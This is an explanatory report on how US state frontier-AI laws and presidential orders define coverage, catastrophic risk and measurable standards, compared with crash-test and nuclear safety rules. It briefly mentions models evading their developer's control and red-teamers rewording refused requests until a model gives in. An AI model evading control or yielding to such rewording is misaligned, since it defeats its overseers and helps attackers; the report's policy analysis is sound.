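# Measurable safety standards in US federal and state AI laws and executive orders

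## What counts as a measurable safety standard, and which US laws and orders are in question?

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. It has a few presidential orders and, since September 2025, three state laws that apply to the companies building the most capable AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois passed these laws to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A 2023 presidential order aimed to make AI safer. The next administration cancelled it, then in 2026 ordered its own program for testing how well AI models can hack.

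These texts contain many numbers, but none of those in California's statute, SB 53, is a safety standard in the way a speed limit is, because none sets how dangerous a model may be. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, the thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue determine which companies the law covers. Two others, 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage, describe the size of disaster lawmakers had in mind. The last is a deadline of 15 days for companies to report an incident.

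### Five elements, and a car that has all of them

A safety standard is measurable if an outsider can check compliance and reach the same answer as the company would. That takes five things:

1. Coverage: who or what has to comply.
2. Quantity: the thing the tester measures, in some unit.
3. Procedure: how the tester measures it, in enough detail that two laboratories would get roughly the same number.
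4. Limit: the value that separates a pass from a fail.
5. Consequence: what happens after a fail.

Many rules have only some of these elements. When a rule sets a limit but no test procedure, each company can pick a test it expects to pass. Nobody has to act on the score from a prescribed test if the rule sets no limit.

The federal frontal crash test for cars has all the elements of a measurable safety standard. It is part of Standard No. 208, on occupant crash protection (*49 CFR § 571.208*), which covers passenger cars, trucks, buses and "multipurpose passenger vehicles", which include SUVs and minivans. In the head-injury part of the belted test for newer cars, the laboratory runs the car straight into a fixed, rigid barrier at any speed up to 35 miles per hour (up to 30 for older classes of vehicle). A dummy the size of an average man sits belted in each front seat next to a door, and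 instruments in its head record acceleration. The injury figures come from the first 300 milliseconds after impact.

From that recording the laboratory works out a number called HIC15, the head injury criterion over 15 milliseconds. Take any stretch of the crash no longer than 15 milliseconds. Average the head's acceleration over that stretch, in multiples of g (the acceleration of gravity), raise the average to the power 2.5, and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds:

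HIC15 = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The limit is 700, which a head would reach if it slowed at a steady rate of about 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds.

Much of the standard is devoted to making that number repeatable. It sets rules for filtering the signal and allows the angle of the dummy's torso to be off by no more than two degrees. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge, also keeps a laboratory manual, NHTSA's *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection*, with separate appendices on how to seat different dummies and how to check the recording equipment. The manual is now at revision 13, and its revision log goes back to at least 1981.

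The fifth element is in the federal vehicle safety statute, not the standard itself. A manufacturer may not sell a car that fails the standard. If it has already sold such cars, it must recall them and fix them for free, and it may also be fined.

In one frontal crash test at 56.3 kilometers per hour (35 mph), NHTSA recorded HIC15 values of 138.4 and 120.8 for the two dummies, below the threshold of 700. The agency ran this test for its consumer ratings rather than to check compliance, but it used the same head-injury measure and threshold.

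The purpose of Standard No. 208 is to reduce deaths and injuries in car crashes. The Code of Federal Regulations sets its requirements in terms of "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes". HIC15, measured on the dummy's head, is a proxy for head injury in people. Engineers argued over the proxy before writing it down, and regulators have changed it over time. Some vehicles fall under an older version, which uses a window of 36 milliseconds and a limit of 1,000. The AI laws also aim to reduce harm, but it is harder to say whether they have any proxy for it, and no candidate is as generally accepted as HIC15.

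### Results, steps and publications

HIC15 is part of a performance standard, a rule that sets a required result and leaves the method largely to the company. Standard No. 208 requires front airbags, but the carmaker can choose how to tune the airbags, the belts and the crumpling of the hood, as long as the dummy's measurements stay within the limits.

A process duty instead sets steps that the company must follow. The main duty in SB 53 is of this kind. A large frontier developer, roughly an AI company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. An official can check whether the framework exists and, with enough access, whether staff followed it. But a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model if the steps were poor.

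Disclosure duties specify what a company must publish, and SB 53 also contains these. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. The law does not require good results, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can enforce that ban.

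Disclosure duties can also be precise. Standard No. 208, for example, requires a warning label on the sun visor, with the word "WARNING" in black on a yellow heading and a message area of at least 30 square centimeters. An inspector could check the label with a ruler but would learn nothing about how the car behaves in a crash. Similarly, the reporting deadlines in the state AI laws are measurable, but meeting them shows only that the company reported on time. When someone claims that an AI law has "measurable requirements", it is worth checking which of the three kinds they mean.

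The kinds can also blend. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. If the framework includes a firm numerical limit, that limit starts to work like a performance standard, though, unusually, the regulated company chose the number.

### Frontier models, compute and two ways of testing

The state laws define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

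Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers usually count in FLOP (floating-point operations). All three state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that total in between eleven and twelve days at full speed, but it would take longer in practice because chips run well below full speed.

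Training compute measures how much computation was used to train a model. Two models with the same total can differ considerably in capability, and a developer can know the total without running any safety tests. Training compute therefore supplies only the first of the five elements, coverage.

AI's closest equivalent to a crash test is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to making weapons, scored by the share the model gets right. An evaluation like this provides a quantity and a procedure, but not a limit. The usual candidate for the limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluations and thresholds are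 supposed to work together. The developer announces in advance how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what level of ability will trigger a stronger response, and which security measures will follow at each level. It then runs the tests at set intervals.

Red-teaming is less standardized. People, or sometimes other AI models, play the part of an attacker and try to make the model misbehave, for instance by rewording a request it has refused until it gives in. They improvise because real attackers do. This is a drawback for regulators, since the outcome depends on how skilled the red team was and how long it had. If one team finds nothing serious in two weeks, that is useful information, but a second team might well find something in an afternoon. It is therefore much easier for a law to require red-teaming than to set a pass mark for it.

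### What an executive order can and cannot require

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use it to tell them what to study, what to buy, which laws to enforce first and what conditions to attach to money they control. It is not a statute, and a president cannot use one to create a new legal duty for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In the classic case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order because he had no such authority.

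An order can still bind companies if Congress has already passed a law that gives the president or an agency authority over them, but otherwise it can only invite them to cooperate. Export control laws and the Defense Production Act of 1950 both provide such authority. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their largest training runs.

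The June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, is mostly voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security. Developers can choose whether to submit their models for federal testing before release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Taft also expects that participation may become an industry norm, and that the government's tests may shape later regulation or purchasing rules. That seems plausible, but such pressure would not be a legal duty.

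A president also cannot repeal a state law by order. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, targets state AI laws but overturns none of them, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains. It directs federal agencies to challenge some of them, to make certain federal funding conditional, and to propose a law that would replace them. Federal law displacing state law is called preemption, and for these state laws it generally takes an act of Congress, according to Zhang and colleagues. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models. It is unclear whether such a standard could displace state law without a clear grant of power from Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

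Executive orders are also easy to undo. The next president can cancel one with a signature, so a standard that exists only in an order may not outlast the administration that issued it. President Trump cancelled the Biden order this way, and in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he later described this as revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

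### The laws and orders, by date

| Measure | What happened | In one line | In force on December 5, 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden signed it in October 2023 | Federal safety work on AI, with reports from developers of the largest models | No. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | California's first attempt at a broad AI safety law | No. It never became law |
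| California SB 53 | Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| Executive Order 14365 | President Trump signed it on December 11, 2025 | Directs agencies to contest state AI laws | Yes, since signing. It binds agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026 | Close to California's law, with faster incident reports | No. It starts on January 1, 2027 |
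| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026 | Voluntary federal testing of AI models' hacking ability | Yes, since signing. Companies may decline |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 | California's template plus a yearly outside audit | No. It starts on January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |

As of early December 2026, California's is the only state law on frontier models in force, and two more take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three as sharing one core template. Long passages match word for word, including nearly all of the definition of catastrophic risk.

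SB 53's duties for developers have applied since the start of 2026. The National Law Review notes that some provisions take effect only in 2027. In the text of the law, the 2027 dates apply to the state's own duties, such as producing annual summaries of incidents and advising on updates to the definitions.

New York's RAISE Act has two signing dates because of a state practice called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the practice lets a New York governor negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders and its sponsor. Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that changes would follow, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) dates the signing of those changes to March 27. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),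 replaced the whole article that the December version had added and moved the start date from ninety days after enactment to January 1, 2027. Commentary on the RAISE Act from before the spring of 2026 therefore often describes rules that developers will never have to follow.

Illinois's requirements appear to take effect at different times. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists the safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports under the date of January 1, 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as sent to the governor, applies that date only to the framework and the audit. The sections on transparency and incident reports have no date of their own, so they appear to start with the rest of the act in January 2027. If so, a large developer releasing a new model in 2027 will have to summarize the risk assessments it made under its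 framework before Illinois requires it to have one. This should cause little trouble, since California already requires a framework.

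## How do the laws decide which models are covered?

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations began as a placeholder. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which AI models were powerful enough that their developers should report on them. Until the Secretary decided, the order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or decimals. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have excluded nearly all of them.

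The order also had a vaguer definition, covering models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk". Applying that definition took more judgment than applying the placeholder, which took almost none because the compute total was the only test for a general-purpose model, as the legal analysis *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule but never finalized it. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left the biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It also said the 10²⁶ line was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal, but California's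 legislature had already used the number in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. California later used it in SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted it from there.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Does later training count? | Money test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Not stated | None |
| Commerce's 2024 proposed rule | 10²⁶ in a training run | "Training" includes fine-tuning, but no rule on adding runs together | None |
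| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Separate line of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Yes | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Yes | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Yes | Same as California |

None of the three state laws sets a lower compute threshold for biology models. They also cover only general-purpose models, so a model trained only on genomes would probably fall outside all of them, however much compute its training used.

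### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In many current models, only part of the network is active for each token, so N counts only the parameters in that part.

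Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

That is just under the threshold. Suppose the developer then adds 10% to the compute by training the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The total becomes about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

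All three state laws use the second figure. AGORA's copy of SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text use the same words. The 2023 order had no such clause, so a developer could have argued that only the first figure counted.

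Ordinary fine-tuning will rarely change whether a model is covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, which would bring the example to only 9.7 × 10²⁵. The clause matters more for long reinforcement learning runs.

When one company fine-tunes another's frontier model, the modified model's compute total includes the original training run, so the model is over the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so the company doing the fine-tuning seems not to be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly reads New York's definition as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other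 developers' models.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model, such as a cloud provider, can also calculate the total without the formula, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually achieved and the training time. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations when they run at 40% of peak for 150 days.

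The state laws prescribe neither method. Commerce's proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but the state laws don't specify how to count them. AI chips often do both in a single step, and a developer that counted the pair as one operation would halve its total, turning 1.06 × 10²⁶ into 5.3 × 10²⁵. Commerce described counting two as the industry convention, so a developer that tried this would probably lose the argument, but legislators could easily have settled the point in the text.

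### The revenue test

A company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner.

All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. A new laboratory owned by a big retailer would therefore qualify from its first frontier model, while an independent laboratory with $400 million in sales would not, even if it had billions from investors. The independent laboratory would still have to produce a transparency report, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as less stringent, but it would not need a safety framework.

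New York's legislature first tried a spending test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered a developer once its compute costs had passed $5 million for any one frontier model and $100 million overall. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the same total but appears to tie the $5 million figure to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and the new definitions do not mention distillation.

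Training cost is harder to measure than revenue, which is already in a company's accounts. Calculating it involves awkward choices, such as what price to put on chips the company already owns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened, lists monetary cost among the measures that are hard to calibrate across developers. But spending on training, unlike total revenue, at least indicates how much AI development a company does.

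Coverage can also depend on location and type of institution. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. California and Illinois set no threshold for how much a developer must do in the state, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

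### How well does compute track danger?

Lawmakers use compute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, "which are in turn a proxy for risk". Both proxies can become less reliable, and most of the criticism is about using compute as a proxy for capabilities.

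One problem with compute thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally dangerous model could take only 7.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the most widely discussed threat to rules based on compute. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

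California's legislators anticipated this problem. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which would have brought in cheap, capable models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and added the $100 million cost floor, which would have exempted models that used a lot of compute but cost less than that. SB 53 has neither the performance test nor the cost floor.

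Distillation widens the gap. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability for far less compute. Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes its own training run and later modifications, but the text does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model trained from scratch would therefore most likely count as a small one. If the same company built both, it is already a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the small model. An outside company that distilled the model might have no obligations under the law.

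*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference compute, the compute spent when someone uses a model. A model can use this compute to improve its results without further training, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of compute for inference to every one for training, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

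Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls the danger to compute thresholds existential because a model below the threshold might, with enough inference, become as powerful as those above it. The main limitation, according to Ord, is that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference overcomes. But the essay includes a chart in which compute rises by a factor of 10,000 with no plateau.

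Two proposals would make the thresholds account for inference. Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would be fairly simple to apply, but so many developers now train their models to reason at length that the lower threshold might become the main one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, proposes converting excess inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a thousandfold excess of inference is worth roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would count as having used 2 × 10²⁶. This method tracks ability more closely, but the developer has to know how much inference people will use, and customers may decide that long after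 training ends.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster than linearly. Many of those will be well behind the best models of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems, but the state laws don't raise it automatically. The revenue test reduces this problem, since small developers have lighter duties and one large company may account for many of the 81 models.

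A single threshold can be too high to cover an efficient new model and too low to exclude an ordinary one. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models but also leave out more of the efficient new ones.

### Why lawmakers still use it

The arguments for using compute are mostly practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives three advantages: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. Test results are not available until the model exists. Data on real-world impact comes even later, and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may never have it.

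Experts are also more likely to agree on a model's compute than on its danger. Two experts could disagree over whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. Given the model's size and training data, they should agree on its compute to within a modest margin, and the difference would matter only for models near the threshold. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use. A law could fix this by requiring records.

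Pistillo and Villalobos point out that avoiding the threshold by replacing training with inference also makes every use of the model more expensive, which would discourage a company with millions of customers. The expense would deter a small group with a single harmful goal much less, since that group might need only a few answers.

*Beyond Training* seems right that compute is a useful first screen for finding models that deserve attention, but that it does not govern what happens after training. Under the state laws, though, a model below the compute threshold does not count as a frontier model, however badly it does on a safety test.

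Because its threshold can become outdated, California requires a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend any changes it thinks the law needs in how it defines a frontier model and the two classes of developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the yearly due dates.

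SB 53 also requires the department to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three, so the criteria favor keeping it, perhaps with a different threshold. The department must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the act's purposes. The June 2026 executive order would be awkward to follow, since it selects models by a classified threshold for hacking ability.

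The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new act to change the compute figure. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the figure by regulation from 2027. New York and Illinois have weaker versions of the review. Their agencies' annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029, must include recommended updates to the law, "if any".

### Regulating companies instead of models

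Another response is to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of sorting models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this approach. It contends that thresholds written before reasoning models arrived would have missed some of those models, even though they were plainly among the most capable. It also questions whether the model will remain a stable unit to regulate. If developers move to continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, it becomes hard to tell when it has become a new model.

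The state laws are only partly company-based. The revenue test applies only to a company that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. A fully company-based rule would require a leading developer to manage the risks of everything it builds, including distilled models and small models that run for hours on a single problem.

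Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-level thresholds may cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because they may not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business. New York's abandoned $100 million test came closer to separating them because it counted only spending on frontier models, but it again raised the problem of measuring cost.

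A company-based rule would also do little about capable models from small developers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

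## What harm are the laws meant to prevent, and can the risk be measured?

Most of a large frontier developer's duties, including its safety framework and risk assessments, concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines what the company has to look for.

In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that something the company does with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. That includes developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

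- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The harm must both be large enough and happen by one of these routes. Summaries sometimes leave this unclear. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the sizes and routes in one series, as if any one of them were enough.

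### What the words leave open

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident with 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify. Property can be intangible, so damage to things like data probably counts. A fall in share prices does not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for California legislators. Without that exclusion, a hack that did little direct damage could reach $1 billion just by lowering the victim's share price.

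The law doesn't define "a single incident". Suppose a model acting alone releases a computer worm that does $200,000 of damage at each of 10,000 companies over three weeks. The damage totals $2 billion, and most people would probably call the attack one incident. If the model instead ran 1,000 unrelated frauds worth $2 million each, the total would be the same, but the model's developer could reasonably count 1,000 incidents, each far below the law's damage threshold.

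The text doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" either. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position could anticipate it, and material if it is important enough to affect a decision. "Material" probably rules out far-fetched risks, but the text doesn't specify whether the cutoff is closer to one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

A model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its main cause, as long as it makes a real difference. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's. The New York State Legislature also excluded losses of equity in a separate section.

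The Illinois General Assembly used the same definition of catastrophic risk, though the act's definitions do not mention equity. Its definition of "deploy" is slightly different because it excludes giving outsiders a model mainly for research. This should rarely matter, because the definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing, storing and using a model.

### What falls outside

All three states exclude risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

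The list of routes excludes more than these exceptions do. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and supervises each step. Because of this meaningful human oversight, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition even if it killed hundreds of people, unless the model also escaped someone's control. This is odd, since the California legislature listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger in its own findings.

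Plain accidents may not be covered either. If a model running a chemical plant makes a mistake and the resulting leak kills 100 people, nobody has built a weapon and the model has not evaded anyone's control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but probably not of murder or assault.

The listed routes to catastrophe mostly leave out slow or spread-out damage. They don't include the "systemic risks" that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes, such as job losses, market concentration, and hospitals and banks depending on the same flawed model. They also leave out propaganda and deepfakes, which the committee discusses.

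Part of the reason is political. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added exemptions, including ones for public information and lost equity.

The working group that Governor Newsom convened had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add beyond older technology such as search engines. On that principle, the committee also argued that each listed route involves an ability that used to require an expert. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide that person through making a pathogen.

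Legislators had good reason to worry about the worst outcomes, but the risk of these is harder to measure because they have the least data. The committee noted that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job displacement had already had real-world effects, while the evidence on mass attacks and loss of control was still debated.

### Size without likelihood

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set how large a harm must be. They do not set how likely it may be. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. (Strictly, the loss must be slightly more than $1 billion.) The expected yearly loss is the probability multiplied by the size:

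Safer model: 1/10,000 × $1 billion = $100,000

Riskier model: 1/100 × $1 billion = $10 million

Over ten years, the riskier model has nearly a 10% chance of causing the disaster, and the safer one about 0.1%. No state law specifies whether either risk is acceptable. A third model, with an even chance each year of causing a $900 million loss, has an expected annual loss of $450 million, 45 times that of the riskier of the first two. But a $900 million loss is too small to count as catastrophic.

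Neither the California law nor the New York law sets a limit on the likelihood of harm, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) seems too generous in citing them as part of a shift toward "measurable risk thresholds".

### How the nuclear regulator chose a probability

US nuclear law began with a similar gap. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 provided a method, regulators could not calculate how likely a serious accident was. They relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection.

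A year later, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed limiting the chance of an accident as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner to one in a million per year of reactor operation. The proposal paired the size of an accident with a maximum frequency, which the AI laws do not do.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If the risk from other accidents were 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Regulators also use a simpler benchmark, that the chance of severe damage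 to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

Since such accidents are too rare to count, engineers calculate their probability from smaller failures. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

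Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 50, so both fail one time in 2,500. Operators then fail to restore cooling in one case out of ten:

1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 per year

That calculation assumes the generators fail independently. If a flood disables both in one of every 200 outages, the risk rises to about 1 in 37,000. Engineers add up the risks of many such sequences and compare the total with the benchmark.

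The commission decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, so individual plants do not have to meet the goals. Its staff use the goals to judge whether the rules as a whole are strict enough and whether a new requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants. The goals cover only deaths, although the commission debated including property damage.

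The 1986 policy also included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Staff spent years trying to define a large release, but found that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals. In 1993 the commission let them stop trying.

### Building the same kind of estimate for AI

Jackson and colleagues review a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, which works in a similar way:

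1. Scenario: The analysts choose an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using malware to shut down a payments network.
2. Chain of events: They list the steps that must succeed, the number of attempts each year and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Baseline: They estimate each number without help from AI, using past incidents.
4. Effect of AI: Experts look at a model's test scores and judge how much it would change each number.
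5. Combination: The analysts give each estimate a range. A computer then draws thousands of random values from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range for yearly damage.

Suppose the criminals make 20 attempts a year. On each attempt, they have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 10% chance of avoiding detection, then a 5% chance of shutting the network down. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, or an average of one success every 50 years. If each success costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year. A model that made each step 1.5 times as likely to succeed would raise that to $67.5 million.

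Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks in 2025. They broke the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques, and used AI models' scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they studied. In some scenarios attackers gained new abilities, while in others they could attack more often or needed less skill.

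This helps show where defenses would do the most good. But human experts, and language models standing in for experts, judged how a test score relates to a real attack, so the results are closer to organized opinion than to a measurement like HIC15.

In 2025, Jackson and others proposed a separate method meant to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. The estimate could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. If the estimates were good enough, this would fill the gap in the state laws fairly directly.

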